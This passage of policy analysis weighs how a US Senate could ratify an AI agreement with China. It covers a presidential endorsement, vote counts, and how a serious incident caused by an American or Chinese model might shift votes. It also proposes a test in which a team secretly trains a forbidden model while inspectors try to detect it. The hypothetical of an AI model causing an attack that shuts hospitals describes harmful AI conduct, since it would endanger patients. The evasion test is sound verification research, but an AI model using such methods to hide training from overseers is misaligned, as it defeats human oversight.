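A presidential endorsement would move the most votes. If Trump negotiated a treaty with Xi and 30 Republicans followed him, supporters would need only 37 Democrats. Unions and defenders of state laws would then have more influence, because the undecided senators would be Democrats, some of whom might hesitate to give Trump a victory. An endorsement is unlikely for now. In September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

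A serious incident could change his mind or persuade Congress to act on domestic rules without him. Solender describes several bipartisan efforts that began within a week of public warnings from AI company employees. He also notes that Congress passed large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. But Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law that fall. The Hugging Face breach caused no deaths and affected few voters directly. An attack that shut hospitals for a week would put far more pressure on senators.

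The effect would also depend on which country's model caused the incident. If the model was American, Congress might regulate American developers and put off an agreement with China. If it was Chinese, some senators would want an agreement more urgently, while others would conclude that China could not be trusted to keep one. Beijing's willingness to use the new hotline could decide which group was larger.

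A tested verification system would persuade fewer senators at first, but they might include Young and Rounds, who would listen to retired officers. The test would have to resemble real cheating. A team could try to train a forbidden model inside a large data center while inspectors tried to catch it, and the government could then publish how often the inspectors succeeded. If the team usually avoided detection, supporters of a slowdown would have to accept much lower limits on training or find another way to detect cheating.
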